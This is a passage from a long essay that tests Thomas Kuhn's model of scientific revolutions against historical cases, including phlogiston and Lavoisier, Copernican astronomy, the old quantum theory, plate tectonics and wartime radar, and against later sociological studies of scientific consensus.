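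Chemists on both sides also weighed their materials. The Swedish phlogistonist Torbern Bergman used weights to calculate the proportion of phlogiston in different metals. Blumenthal (2013) notes in *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution* that Cavendish used the balance more accurately than Lavoisier did. Lavoisier stood out for how persistently he weighed and how much he built on the results. He could not use the balance to test for caloric, though, because he had defined it as weightless.

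Some chemists could work for years without choosing a side. Martin Klaproth, Germany's most famous chemist of the period, spent most of his career analysing minerals, which Lavoisier's system did not cover. In 1792 he told the Prussian academy that he could not decide between the theories until he had instruments precise enough to repeat the synthesis of water. As far as historians know, he never repeated it, but by 1807 he had accepted Lavoisier's system in his teaching. Klein suggests that it was easier to teach because it was a single consistent system, whereas each phlogistonist had his own.

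Other historians think the central change was a slow one in the idea of composition, which Robert Siegfried and Betty Jo Dobbs drew attention to in 1968. In Siegfried's account, chemists gradually stopped thinking of elements as metaphysical causes and began to define them by what they could do in the laboratory, a process that ended with John Dalton's atoms. Klein objects that Siegfried confuses the old blended materials with the newer compounds, whose ingredients did not have to be elements. Chang agrees with Siegfried and Dobbs, and thinks that anyone looking for the origin of modern chemistry should end the revolution with Dalton instead of Lavoisier. The decisive step did not coincide with the change from phlogiston to oxygen, whether it came in 1718 or in 1808.

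Klein's conclusion depends partly on what she means by a revolution. She reserves the word for changes as deep as a political upheaval, whereas Kuhn allowed for revolutions that only a few specialists notice. In his late work he also proposed identifying revolutions by changes in classification, and the reversal of simple and compound substances is a good candidate for such a change. Her evidence counts more strongly against his remark about a different world and his view that standards and methods usually shift with theory.

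### What chemists lost with phlogiston

Kuhn thought that revolutions bring losses. A Kuhn loss is a problem that the old paradigm could solve, or a fact it could explain, but that the new one at first cannot. One of his examples was the resemblance among metals. Metals are generally shiny and malleable, and phlogistonists could explain this by saying that all metals contain phlogiston. Lavoisier treated each metal as a separate simple substance and had no explanation for the resemblance. Paul Hoyningen-Huene, a philosopher who defends Kuhn's account of the episode, thinks that chemists could explain it again only with the electron theory of metals, more than a hundred years later.

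Blumenthal rejects the example. Phlogiston was also supposed to be an ingredient of sulphur, phosphorus and everything else that burns, so it cannot explain what sets metals apart. The comparison with electrons fails for the same reason, because sulphur, an insulator, would also need free electrons. A phlogistonist could answer that metallic properties appear only when phlogiston combines with a calx, but he would then have to say what all calces have in common, so the explanation that chemists lost was a weak one.

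Kuhn also drew the broader conclusion from this case that chemists changed their standards and no longer expected a theory to explain the qualities of compounds. Blumenthal finds no historical evidence for this and points out that Kuhn's source gave none. Klein's study contains evidence against it, since Lavoisier still explained the properties of compounds by their ingredients, for instance by attributing the taste of acids to oxygen.

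The English chemist William Odling identified a more convincing loss in 1871, in an argument that Chang revives in *Is Water H2O?*. Odling credited the phlogistonists with seeing that all combustible bodies have the same power, which people can release and use. They also saw, he said, that this power can pass to a body that could not burn before, as when charcoal passes it to a calx and the calx becomes a metal. By Odling's time this power was called energy. Lavoisier had located it in oxygen gas, as caloric, and could not convincingly explain why other gases that contained caloric did not support burning.

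Odling had the advantage of hindsight, and most phlogistonists had thought of phlogiston as a material ingredient. The energy released by burning also depends on the fuel and the oxygen together, so neither theory located it quite correctly. But the phlogistonists had noticed a real pattern in how the ability to burn passes from one substance to another. Lavoisier's followers, who concentrated on where the oxygen went, had less reason to study it.

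### Whether chemists dropped phlogiston too early

Chang argues in the book that they did. If chemists had kept phlogiston, he suggests, the concept might have split in two, with one part leading to the conservation of energy and the other to the electron. Nobody can test this, but he has better evidence that Lavoisier's theory was not clearly superior at the time and that fewer chemists fully accepted it than textbooks suggest.

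Contemporaries knew that the theory had serious problems. They could not extract the oxygen that muriatic acid (now hydrochloric acid) was supposed to contain, and Lavoisier trusted that better techniques would succeed. The theory also held that the heat of combustion came from the caloric that made oxygen a gas, but Lavoisier's friend Claude-Louis Berthollet pointed out that gunpowder burns well using oxygen in solid form. Charcoal also gives off heat when it burns, even though its product is a gas and should have kept its caloric. In 1802 Thomas Thomson wrote in a popular textbook that Lavoisier had not sufficiently explained combustion.

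To show that the conversion was incomplete, Chang lists 24 people who resisted Lavoisier's system wholly or in part. Eleven held out against it, eight compromised or stayed neutral, and five were new critics, most of them younger. In 1800 Joseph Banks, president of the Royal Society, advised the astronomer William Herschel to write "radiant heat" instead of "caloric", because the French system "already totters on its base". In Germany, Johann Wilhelm Ritter used the new battery to argue that water was an element after all. He thought hydrogen was water combined with negative electricity and oxygen was water combined with positive electricity, a view much like Cavendish's.

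The list includes some doubtful cases. Bergman, Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Pierre-Joseph Macquer all died before Lavoisier published his textbook in 1789, and Cavendish had unofficially given up phlogiston by January 1787. Chang also acknowledges that most of the new critics were not phlogistonists. But the list shows that many chemists accepted some parts of Lavoisier's system and not others. Some used oxygen to explain weights and kept phlogiston to explain what we would now call energy. Berthollet helped create the new chemical names but doubted Lavoisier's theory of acids. These chemists don't fit Kuhn's claim that a scientist either adopts the new view as a whole or keeps the old one.

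Geoffrey Blumenthal and James Ladyman think that phlogiston's problems were bad enough to justify dropping it. By the 1780s there were several phlogiston theories, which contradicted one another. In their view, each of the main ones either reached an impasse or included something that even other phlogistonists could not accept. Scheele, for example, burned hydrogen in air over water, saw a fifth of the air disappear, and could not find the product. He decided that the product was heat, which had escaped through the glass, but closed vessels do not lose weight when something burns inside them. Priestley kept changing his mind about what dephlogisticated air was made of, and at one point proposed nitrous acid and earth. Richard Kirwan abandoned phlogiston in 1791 because he could not devise an experiment that would prove it existed.

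The disagreement is sharpest over Cavendish's theory of 1784, in which Chang sees no contradictions but Blumenthal and Ladyman find many inconsistencies. When Cavendish exploded hydrogen and oxygen, he obtained a little nitrous acid along with water, and chemists at the time disputed where the acid came from. He showed through careful trials that it formed only if nitrogen was present as an impurity. Lavoisier's group concluded that the acid was a compound of nitrogen and oxygen. Cavendish thought it came from the breakdown of nitrogen, but by 1788 he had accepted their explanation. If the two sides had no common measure, it is hard to explain why one of the ablest phlogistonists accepted his opponents' reading of his own experiment.

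In *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766-1791*, Blumenthal and Ladyman compare the theories on many separate points, including water, acids, heat and the different gases. Chang objected that many earlier comparisons listed the failures of phlogiston and skipped Lavoisier's, so comparing both sides is the right kind of answer to him. The comparison also counts against a strong form of incommensurability. Chang is closer to Kuhn here, because he agrees that logic and experiment alone could not settle the dispute and that it was reasonable for some chemists to resist. Kuhn's example of such a chemist was Priestley. According to Blumenthal (2019), writers who cite Priestley's objections to the new chemistry generally give no details of the late theory he was defending.

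Blumenthal's chronology is a problem for Kuhn's claim that crisis comes before replacement. Lavoisier published his theory of combustion in 1777 but avoided open conflict over phlogiston for years. In 1785, after the composition of water had allowed him to complete the theory, he declared Stahl's phlogiston imaginary. His colleague Antoine Fourcroy later recalled that Lavoisier had been alone in his opinion until then. French chemists became generally aware of a crisis and divided into rival schools only after this attack. Blumenthal also doubts that phlogiston chemistry was ever a paradigm in Kuhn's full sense, because its exemplars are hard to name and its practitioners were discovering new gases instead of solving set puzzles.

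The two sides are partly answering different questions. Blumenthal and Ladyman give good reasons for most chemists to have abandoned the phlogiston theories that existed by 1790. Chang's pluralism requires only that someone should have kept developing the idea of phlogiston, and a theory in trouble may still deserve a few supporters. His evidence that someone should have is weaker, because it depends on discoveries that chemists might have made but didn't.

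Lavoisier's own theories later began to fail. Humphry Davy argued that muriatic acid contains only hydrogen and chlorine, which ended the oxygen theory of acids, and physicists later gave up caloric. Chang argues that phlogiston nevertheless stayed abandoned because chemists were by then committed to explaining substances by stable components with definite weights. Blumenthal adds that caloric was easy to remove from Lavoisier's system, because chemists could still say what water, metals and calces were made of. Stahl's chemistry could not have survived losing phlogiston in the same way, because every fuel and metal in it was supposed to contain phlogiston.

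## Crisis, replacement and communication between groups

The chemical revolution fits badly with Kuhn's claim that crisis comes before replacement. In 1962 Kuhn applied the claim even to small revolutions, such as the one that followed the discovery of X-rays. In 1969 he claimed only that crises usually come first. One case can't refute this weaker claim, but several more cases in astronomy, physics and geology also fit badly, including one that Kuhn considered among the clearest examples of a crisis.

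### The epicycles that nobody added

Kuhn called the state of astronomy before Copernicus a "scandal", and popular versions of the story go further. The 1969 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* claimed that by the thirteenth century astronomers needed 40 to 60 epicycles (small circles whose centres travel around larger ones) for each planet.

In *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975), the astronomer and historian Owen Gingerich tested the claim that inaccurate predictions had put astronomy in crisis before Copernicus. He compared sixteenth-century ephemerides, tables that predicted where the planets would appear, with modern computations of where the planets had been, and graphed the errors. Johannes Stoeffler's tables, calculated with Ptolemy's theory, had errors about the same size as those of Johannes Stadius, who was the first to use Copernicus's numbers for a major ephemeris.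 Ptolemaic tables sometimes misplaced Mars by as much as 5 degrees, and Copernican tables were still wrong by nearly as much in 1625. Copernicus therefore did not end any crisis that inaccuracy might have caused.

Copernicus did not make the calculations simpler either. Gingerich counted the circles each system needs to give the longitudes of the sun, moon and planets, and found 18 for Copernicus and 15 for Ptolemy. He also recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, the thirteenth-century tables that astronomers still used in 1500. Their makers had kept almost all of Ptolemy's numbers and his original scheme, with one epicycle each for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Gingerich then used the tables to generate daily positions for three centuries. These agreed so closely with Stoeffler's that he concluded Stoeffler had used the same plain scheme. Astronomers had recorded almost no observations before 1450,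 so they had little reason to add circles.

Kuhn took Copernicus's complaint that his predecessors had assembled a monster as a description of a crisis. Gingerich thinks the complaint was aesthetic. In Ptolemy's system, an astronomer could enlarge one planet's orbit without changing the others, whereas in Copernicus's the relative sizes of the orbits are fixed. But Ptolemy's system had always had this defect, so the defect cannot explain why the change came in the sixteenth century. Gingerich looks for the explanation outside astronomy, especially in printing, which let Copernicus own the tables and textbooks he needed and later kept his own book from being forgotten. Gingerich grants that the slow drift of the equinoxes, which troubled astronomers, motivated Copernicus, but a sun-centred system does not follow from it.

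In *Was There a Crisis Before the Copernican Revolution?*, Griffiths defends Kuhn. The equal errors show that the new system was no better at first, but astronomers could still have been unhappy with the old one. Copernicus may have thought that his system had more room for improvement. Griffiths also points out that Kuhn never said that complexity meant more circles. Astronomers had two rival methods, Ptolemy's and an older one that used only spheres centred on the earth. Girolamo Fracastoro's version of the older method needed 79 spheres.

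The first two points are fair. The third is weaker, because Fracastoro revived the method shortly before Copernicus died, and Copernicus had sketched his own system decades earlier. Griffiths also concedes that Kuhn never named the astronomers who supposedly made Ptolemy's system more complex. The history Kuhn relied on describes failed attempts that astronomers then dropped.

Copernicus may have been responding to a crisis in astrology. *The Copernican Question*, in The Montreal Review, argues that the central problem for him and other skilled astronomers was how to answer the philosopher Pico della Mirandola's 1490s attack on astrology. Kuhn's later view allows for a crisis that begins in a neighbouring field, but this one would have little to do with unsolved puzzles about planetary positions. Gingerich's calculations refute the story that the Ptolemaic system was collapsing under its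 own corrections. A few experts may still have been dissatisfied, but that is much less than a community losing confidence in its paradigm.

### Newton's replacement of Kepler's laws

The philosopher John Watkins replied to Kuhn at a colloquium in London in 1965. He argued in *Against 'Normal Science'* that a successful theory can give way to a new one with very little pressure from anomalies. Before Newton, he wrote, Kepler's laws were the dominant theory of the solar system. Under the first law, each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton's theory is incompatible with Kepler's laws because if all bodies attract one another, as Newton held, the planets pull each other slightly off these ellipses, and the laws can be only approximately true.

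Watkins found one relevant puzzle from before Newton. Saturn strayed from its predicted path whenever it passed Jupiter, and Newton mentioned that this puzzled astronomers. Yet Newton did not treat Kepler's system as a failure, and even stated its first two laws without correcting them. Since Kuhn held that every paradigm has unsolved puzzles, one more can hardly amount to a crisis. Watkins added that Kuhn gave no way to tell a tolerable number of anomalies from an intolerable one. A historian can only infer that the number was intolerable after scientists have changed their theory.

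*Summary of some criticisms (from others) of Thomas Kuhn on science* (Edward, 2024) recounts a related argument. If a paradigm monopolised a scientist's thinking until another took over, someone would have to invent the new one all at once. Watkins thought this psychologically implausible, and the history of Newton's theory also counts against it. The physicist and historian Pierre Duhem traced the idea that gravity weakens with the square of the distance back through Robert Hooke, Kepler and Copernicus to Aristotle's belief that heavy bodies seek the centre of the earth.

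Kuhn could question whether Kepler's laws were a paradigm. They describe how the planets move but not why, and natural philosophers before Newton disagreed about the cause. On that reading, Newton provided the first generally accepted physics of celestial motion.

Patton (2015), in *Incommensurability and the Bonfire of the Meta-Theories*, offers a more general defence. She reads Kuhn as making crisis part of the definition of a revolution, so a change of theory without a crisis is not a counterexample. This answers Watkins's objection, but it turns a historical claim about what comes before revolutions into part of the meaning of the word "revolution". If we treat the claim as history and count Kepler's laws as a paradigm, Newton's case refutes the 1962 version, on which a crisis is necessary, though the 1969 version allows exceptions.

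### Quantum theory from 1922 to 1925

The case that best fits Kuhn's account comes from his own research. In 1962 he began directing a project to interview quantum physicists and collect their papers. He then wrote a lecture, "The Crisis of the Old Quantum Theory, 1922–1925", which he gave at least four times but never published. Potters, in *Sharpening Philosophical Concepts*, reconstructs it from Kuhn's papers.

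Physicists who used the old quantum theory worked out an electron's possible orbits with classical mechanics and then allowed only those that satisfied quantum rules. Nobody could explain how the classical and quantum parts fitted together. Kuhn did not count this as the crisis, because the difficulty was as old as the theory, and he noted that "crisis in perpetuity is no crisis at all". He also recognised that his claim about crises would be trivial unless a crisis changes what researchers do, because historians can always find problems that an old theory failed to solve.

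Kuhn thought most physicists had left the contradictions for someone else to resolve. Albert Einstein and Erwin Schrödinger wanted to clear them up first and contributed little to the theory's development before 1924. Niels Bohr, Max Born, Arnold Sommerfeld and others accepted the contradictions and extended the theory as far as they could. They had great success, including in explaining the structure of the periodic table, so they expected to solve the remaining puzzles too.

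Around 1922, some of these physicists lost that confidence. Helium is the simplest atom after hydrogen, but no model of it agreed with the measurements. John Van Vleck, Kuhn's future supervisor, suggested in 1922 that only a radical change in the theory would help, and Hendrik Kramers, Born and Werner Heisenberg soon argued much the same. Helium gave them no clue about what to change, but they found clues in the anomalous Zeeman effect (the irregular splitting of some spectral lines in a magnetic field) and in dispersion (how atoms interact with light). Classical physicists had studied dispersion so thoroughly that their results suggested how to rebuild the model of the atom. This work led to matrix mechanics, the first version of the new quantum mechanics, in 1925.

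For each year from 1918 to 1926, Kuhn counted the people who published on each of the three problems. Work on helium peaked in 1922–23 and then fell as physicists turned to the Zeeman effect and dispersion. Once they had matrix mechanics, they returned to helium to see whether they could now solve it. These shifts fit Kuhn's account, and he found them without relying on people's memories, though the counts do not show what anyone felt.

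The historian Suman Seth objects that much of the community felt no crisis, including Sommerfeld's group in Munich, one of the two great centres of quantum research. Seth explains the difference by what each group thought physics was for. The Munich physicists concentrated on solving particular problems and could continue doing so, whereas several of Bohr's associates in Copenhagen were looking for new principles. He adds that many of the people Kuhn interviewed did not remember a crisis, even when Kuhn asked leading questions. The interviews are weak evidence, since Kuhn found that his subjects had forgotten most of the false starts of those years, but they are consistent with what Seth found about Munich.

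Potters replies that Kuhn's view was close to Seth's. In one interview, Kuhn said that the sense of crisis was acute in Göttingen and Copenhagen, weaker in Munich and almost absent in America. This is a good defence of Kuhn as a historian, but it helps his model less, because the model treats a crisis as something that happens to a community.

Wave mechanics, Schrödinger's version of the new theory, creates another difficulty. Kuhn wrote in 1970 that it was a response to a different crisis, which began in 1900 and which most physicists had ignored after 1911. That crisis lasted as long as the old theory did, so by his own rule it should not count. Kuhn could answer that Einstein's old worries became productive only when Einstein connected them to a specific problem about how light scatters from electrons. The claim that crisis comes first still holds for matrix mechanics, but only certain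 research groups were in crisis, not the whole of physics.

### New data from the sea floor

Before the 1960s, most geologists explained continents and mountain chains as relics of the earth's early history or as results of the crust moving up and down. In 1915 Alfred Wegener proposed that continents drift sideways, but few geologists outside the southern hemisphere took him seriously. Within a few years in the mid-1960s, the profession accepted plate tectonics, the theory that thin, rigid plates cover the earth and move horizontally, carrying the continents with them.

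Much of the evidence came from new instruments. Ships could map the ocean floor by timing the echoes of sound pulses. According to Crow's *Faultlines in geology*, Marie Tharp finished drawing maps of the mid-Atlantic floor in 1952 at Columbia University's Lamont observatory, which had sponsored six years of sounding expeditions. The maps showed a deep valley along the crest of the mid-ocean ridge, as if the floor were pulling apart there.

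Other ships towed magnetometers, which detected stripes of rock magnetised in alternating directions. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed that molten rock rises at the ridge, records the direction of the earth's magnetic field as it cools, and then moves away on both sides. Because the field reverses from time to time, the rock forms stripes. If this was right, the stripes on one side of a ridge should mirror those on the other, and by 1966 surveys had shown that they did.

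The same surveys produced the most troubling facts for the theory of fixed continents and the evidence for its replacement, so geologists did not first lose faith in the old theory because of old puzzles and then search for a new one. Rachel Laudan (1981), in *The Recent Revolution in Geology and Kuhn's Theory of Scientific Change*, also notes that geologists accepted drift while they still had no mechanism for it. The lack of a mechanism had been one of the main objections to Wegener and had seemed the most serious puzzle.

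*Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* reports that some of the scientists involved called the shift to plate tectonics a revolution and cited Kuhn. Because they already knew his book, their use of the word is not independent support for his model. In *The Non-Kuhnian Nature of the Recent Revolution in the Earth Sciences*, Frankel (1978) considers whether the case could fit the model if earth science had no paradigm before the 1960s. That would mean earth scientists had solved no geological problems until then and had only argued about which school had the best framework. Frankel concludes that Kuhn's model does not apply. The account is indeed hard to believe, since geologists had already worked out the order of the rock strata.

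Kuhn's 1969 concession that a new instrument from one specialty can cause a crisis in another fits plate tectonics better. In 1977 the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum similarly argued that events in other communities can bring about a revolution in a field without a build-up of anomalies there. If we call the few years of surprise after the magnetic surveys a crisis, then the crisis and its solution arrived almost together, and the crisis explains little about why geologists found the new theory when they did. Plate tectonics therefore limits Kuhn's claim. A field can change its basic theory because it gains a new source of data, even if its old puzzles are no worse than before.

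Historians have largely stopped organising their accounts around crises. In *Crises and the history of science*, Giovannetti-Singh and Kent date this change to the past four decades, but they think the idea of crisis can be revived without its old faults.

### What incommensurability came to mean

Kuhn's claim that the two sides of a revolution lack a common measure drew two early objections. Watkins and the philosopher Israel Scheffler asked how two theories could contradict each other if they had no shared language. Donald Davidson pointed out that Kuhn said old theories could not be translated into modern terms and then explained them in modern English. Kuhn spent much of his later career narrowing the claim and making it more precise.

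Kuhn went back to geometry, where he had found the word "incommensurable". If each short side of a right-angled triangle is 1 unit long, the long side is √2 units, or about 1.414. No unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. But we can still see that the long side is longer and calculate the ratio as precisely as we like. Kuhn wrote, in a passage Patton quotes, that "lack of a common measure does not make comparison impossible". He now called two theories incommensurable if no language exists into which both can be translated without loss.

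Kuhn also confined the loss to small groups of terms. Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Kuhn* reprints excerpts that the philosopher Steven Horst collected. In them, Kuhn writes that a historian can read most of an old scientific text without difficulty because most of its words have kept their meanings. The difficulty comes from a few connected terms that students have to learn together. For example, Aristotle's word for "motion" covers every change with a starting point and an end point, not just changes of place. A reader who knows this can make sense of passages that had looked absurd.

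The word "planet" shows how such a cluster works. For Ptolemy, a planet was a body that goes around the earth, so the sun and the moon were planets and the earth was not. For Copernicus, planets go around the sun. A Copernican could not redefine "planet" alone, because the sun became a star, the earth became a planet, and the moon became a satellite, which was a new kind of thing. But "Mars" and "degree" kept their meanings, and astronomers could still measure the same angle in the sky. In the 1580s Tycho Brahe compared the predictions of Ptolemaic and Copernican tables with his own observations. The Copernican tables usually did better, but Gingerich reports that in December 1586 the older ones gave a clearly better position for Jupiter.

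Davidson's objection is much weaker against this narrower claim. Kuhn later compared the historian to a bilingual person. We can learn how Aristotle used "motion" and explain it in English without having an English word that means the same thing. But the narrower claim also explains much less, because the loss of a few exact translations cannot by itself explain why scientists would have to convert to a new theory rather than be argued into it.

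Kuhn's interviews also gave him an example of partial communication within a single theory. He found that physicists who had studied with Heisenberg in Leipzig from 1928 had never heard of the measurement problems in quantum mechanics unless they had visited Bohr in Copenhagen. They used the new vocabulary to get results and could discuss those results with other physicists, whatever those physicists thought the theory meant.

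### How physicists and engineers built radar

Peter Galison's idea of a trading zone explains how such cooperation can work between groups that differ much more. He borrowed it from studies of trade between people who speak different languages. These traders often develop a pidgin, a simplified language with just enough words for the exchange, and they can agree on a price even if they have quite different ideas of what the goods are for. If later generations grow up speaking the pidgin, it can become a full language, called a creole. Galison thought scientific specialties could form in a similar way.

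His best-known example is the wartime laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology where American physicists and engineers developed microwave radar. Its equipment sent microwaves through waveguides, which are hollow metal pipes with bends, slots and junctions. A physicist such as Julian Schwinger would naturally describe a waveguide by solving Maxwell's equations for the electric and magnetic fields at every point inside it. A radio engineer thought in terms of circuits, whose parts have measurable resistance to a current. Neither approach was enough, because the field equations were very hard to solve for a complicated pipe, and ordinary circuit theory fails when the wavelength is about the size of the equipment.

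The physicists and engineers divided the problem. The fields are complicated near a junction, but in a suitable pipe only one simple wave pattern survives a short distance away. An engineer therefore needs to know only how much of that wave the junction reflects, how much it lets through, and how it shifts the timing. The physicists calculated these effects from the field equations and described an imaginary circuit, made of familiar parts, that would produce them. Engineers could then combine these circuits by rules they already knew, without mastering the field theory, and the physicists could supply the circuits without believing that the pipe contained coils and capacitors.

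The physicists also learned from the exchange. Schwinger later said the work taught him to separate what an experiment can detect from inner details it cannot detect, and that this helped him after the war with the quantum theory of electrons and light.

A trading zone requires less than Kuhn's bilingualism, because each side has to learn only the part of the language that the task needs. The radar case shows that groups can cooperate closely without a full common language, so incommensurability does not rule out close cooperation. However, the physicists and engineers wanted the same device and did not have to decide whose account of waveguides was true, so their success does not show that supporters of competing theories can settle a dispute.

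### A constant lost and regained

Physicists did have to choose between successive theories of how gases respond to an electric field. Midwinter and Janssen (2012), in *Kuhn Losses Regained*, follow the problem through the work of Van Vleck. Some molecules, such as hydrogen chloride (HCl), are slightly positive at one end and negative at the other. An electric field tends to line them up, while heat keeps them tumbling. Their contribution to the gas's electric susceptibility, a measure of how strongly it responds, is

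NCμ²/kT

where N is the number of molecules in a unit of volume, μ is the electric moment of each molecule (the strength of its two-ended charge), T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. In classical physics the number C is 1/3, almost regardless of how one models the molecule. It comes from averaging over all the directions in which a molecule can point.

In the old quantum theory, C depended on the model and on how physicists applied the quantum rules. They inferred μ from measurements on the gas, so a larger C gave a smaller μ. Van Vleck set out the results in 1928.

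| Theory | Value of C | Electric moment of HCl (10⁻¹⁸ electrostatic units) |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, 1912 | 1/3 | 1.034 |
| Old quantum theory, whole quanta, 1921 | 1.54 | 0.481 |
| Old quantum theory, half quanta, 1925 | 4.57 | 0.332 |
| New quantum mechanics, 1926 | 1/3 | 1.034 |

The stable value of C was a Kuhn loss, like the explanations that chemists gave up with phlogiston, but physicists recovered it within a few years. Kuhn had recognised that such losses could be temporary. Unlike the helium problem, the loss of the stable value played no part in the crisis, because hardly anyone had noticed it. Wolfgang Pauli, who found the value of 1.54, reported without alarm that the number now depended on the model, and encouraged experimenters to test it. One tried in 1924 but could not decide between the two theories. Reliable evidence for 1/3 seems to have come only after the new quantum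 mechanics had restored it. Van Vleck then called the earlier results "wonderful nonsense".

Dispersion, which had helped physicists out of the crisis, was a different kind of loss. Classical theories correctly predicted that light would bend unusually near the frequencies that a gas absorbs. Early quantum theories predicted this near the frequencies at which electrons orbit, which are generally different. Experimenters had evidence against the quantum prediction all along, and some supporters of the quantum account tended to overlook it, as Kuhn would expect. But Bohr and others objected early, and Kramers recovered the classical result in 1924, before the new quantum mechanics existed.

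These cases support Kuhn's view that science does not simply accumulate successes, and that a community's interests affect which failures it notices. Physicists were so absorbed in spectra that they paid little attention to susceptibilities. But the cases also count against strong forms of incommensurability. Pauli could propose a single experiment to decide between the classical and quantum formulas, though the experimenters failed to get a decisive result. Van Vleck's best argument against the old quantum values was that they differed from the classical result even at high temperatures, where physicists expected the two theories to agree. He could judge all three theories by that standard.

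Van Vleck's 1932 textbook discusses this loss at length, although Kuhn, his former student, thought that textbooks hide revolutions. Midwinter and Janssen do find Van Vleck's history a little misleading in one important respect, and perhaps slightly self-serving, which is closer to what Kuhn would have predicted.

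## Tests across many cases, and whether the model can be tested

Most of the cases so far count against Kuhn's stronger claims, but historians chose many of them for that reason. In the 1980s a group of philosophers and historians tried to test the claims more fairly by stating them first and then comparing them with commissioned case studies.

### Sixteen commissioned case studies

To work out what to test, Larry Laudan and seven colleagues listed the factual claims that Kuhn, Lakatos, Feyerabend, Laudan himself and others had made about how science develops. The list appeared in *Scientific Change* in 1986, with page references. To make the claims comparable, they replaced each theorist's special vocabulary with neutral terms. Kuhn's paradigms and Lakatos's research programmes both became "guiding assumptions".

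The list has more than a hundred entries on guiding assumptions alone, and many of them contradict one another. It attributes to Kuhn the view that competition between sets of guiding assumptions is the exception, and to Lakatos, Feyerabend and Laudan the view that it is the rule. Another of Kuhn's entries is that new guiding assumptions appear only after scientists have begun to doubt the old ones. Yet another entry is that scientists usually switch within about a decade of recognising acute difficulties. Kuhn and his three main rivals do agree that scientists never reject a set of guiding assumptions until they have an alternative.

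*Scrutinizing Science* (Donovan, Laudan and Laudan, 1988) then presented sixteen case studies in which specialists compared some of these claims with episodes they knew well. The episodes came from the physical sciences and ranged from Galileo's support for Copernicus and Newton's rejection of a mechanical ether to the beginnings of quantum theory. The editors used a method borrowed from science. They started with a general claim, worked out what the historical record should look like if it were true, and checked whether it did.

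The editors concluded that large-scale guiding assumptions exist in the physical sciences and matter a great deal. This supports Kuhn, although Lakatos and Laudan had said much the same. Two other claims seemed to them unfounded. The first, which Lakatos had stressed more than Kuhn, was that successful predictions of new phenomena are especially important when scientists judge a theory. The second was that anomalies are insignificant. Rejecting this second claim counts more against Lakatos, who thought scientists ignore anomalies as long as a programme keeps predicting new facts, than against Kuhn, who thought persistent anomalies lead to a crisis.

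The study of Max Planck and early quantum theory, which bears more directly on crises, argued that a successful or promising alternative forces scientists to see their basic doctrines as gravely flawed. If so, the rival often produces the crisis, as Lavoisier's attack of 1785 did in French chemistry, and Kuhn was wrong that the crisis usually comes first.

These results are weaker than the comparison with laboratory testing suggests. In a seminar handout, *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*, Perry (2022) points out that a single author judged each episode, and that leaving out biology may have affected the conclusions. The editors acknowledged that studies of the biological sciences had more confusion about what the units of change were. Perry also asks how far the results depend on the definition of a scientific community. That definition affects Kuhn's claim that a mature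 field has one paradigm at a time, as it did with the atomic chemists.

Splitting a theory into separate sentences also causes a problem. Cushing (1989), in *The justification and selection of scientific theories*, liked the basic idea of testing models of science but doubted that it made sense to confirm or refute large numbers of specific claims from a massive list. Kuhn's claims depend on one another. For instance, his view that scientists tolerate anomalies makes sense only alongside his view that they stop tolerating them in a crisis.

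The wording can also be wrong. One entry attributes to Kuhn the view that guiding assumptions "are wholly displaced during a revolution", and cites the page where he defined a scientific revolution. But that definition also allows for partial replacement, so a historian who found a case of it would refute the entry but not the definition. The entry has some basis, because Kuhn wrote elsewhere as though paradigms change all at once, but a historian who tests it is testing his most extreme statements.

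Unlike single case studies, the project was still able to make the theorists' disagreements explicit and to gather evidence against a few popular claims from historians who had not set out to attack them. But sixteen episodes, which the editors chose because something important happened in them, can't show how often a science changes its framework without a crisis, or goes through a crisis without changing its framework.

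### Measuring agreement and turnover

Sociologists and economists have instead used data on whole fields. They can't observe a paradigm directly, so they measure something it should affect.

If physicists share a paradigm and sociologists don't, physicists should agree more than sociologists do about which research is worth doing. The sociologist Stephen Cole tested this in *The Hierarchy of the Sciences?* (1983). Part of his evidence came from reviewers' scores for grant proposals at the US National Science Foundation, in ten fields that included solid-state physics, biochemistry, economics and anthropology. Reviewers in the natural sciences disagreed with one another about as much as reviewers in the social sciences did.

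Cole explained this by separating a field's core, the small body of results that everyone accepts and students learn, from its research frontier, which is all the new work, most of which will soon be forgotten. He did find a large difference in the core, where physics and chemistry textbooks relied mostly on old results and sociology textbooks cited mostly recent ones. This suggests that sociologists had much less settled material to teach.

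Cole's finding is awkward for Kuhn, who thought that a paradigm gives scientists their standards for choosing problems as well as their textbook knowledge. But a reviewer's score combines several judgements. Two physicists may both accept quantum mechanics and agree that a measurement would be valuable, but disagree about whether the applicant can carry it out. Kuhn also expected people who share values to apply them differently. So the finding doesn't show that physicists lack a paradigm, but it does mean we can't conclude that a field lacks one because its researchers disagree at the frontier, since researchers in sciences with a very solid core disagree there too.

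In *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text* (2016), James Evans, Charles Gomez and Daniel McFarland used the language of published articles to measure consensus and rapid discovery, two traits that the sociologist Randall Collins had associated with the natural sciences. They compared samples of writing from eight disciplines and found consistent differences between the natural and the social sciences, although the order within each group was not always what people would expect.

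The two studies covered different stages of research, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Cole. A published article has already passed peer review, and its author has to use the field's accepted terms to describe even a controversial result. It may therefore reveal more of the core than a grant proposal does.

Shared language is also an imperfect sign of a shared paradigm. The chemists who wrote water's formula as HO and those who wrote it as H2O used nearly the same words for the same substances and operations, so a computer comparing their articles might have missed a dispute that lasted fifty years. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a discipline contains many of Kuhn's small communities. If each had its own paradigm and jargon, the discipline would look divided even though every specialist worked in a settled field.

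Other researchers have measured change rather than agreement. Kuhn quoted Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. In 1978 David Hull and two colleagues tested this claim and found that younger British scientists had accepted Darwin's theory of evolution faster than older ones, but age accounted for less than a tenth of the variation.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, examines 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. It compares the small fields around them with similar fields whose leading scientist had lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published roughly 8 per cent more. The newcomers' articles drew on different earlier work, and an unusually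 large share became highly cited.

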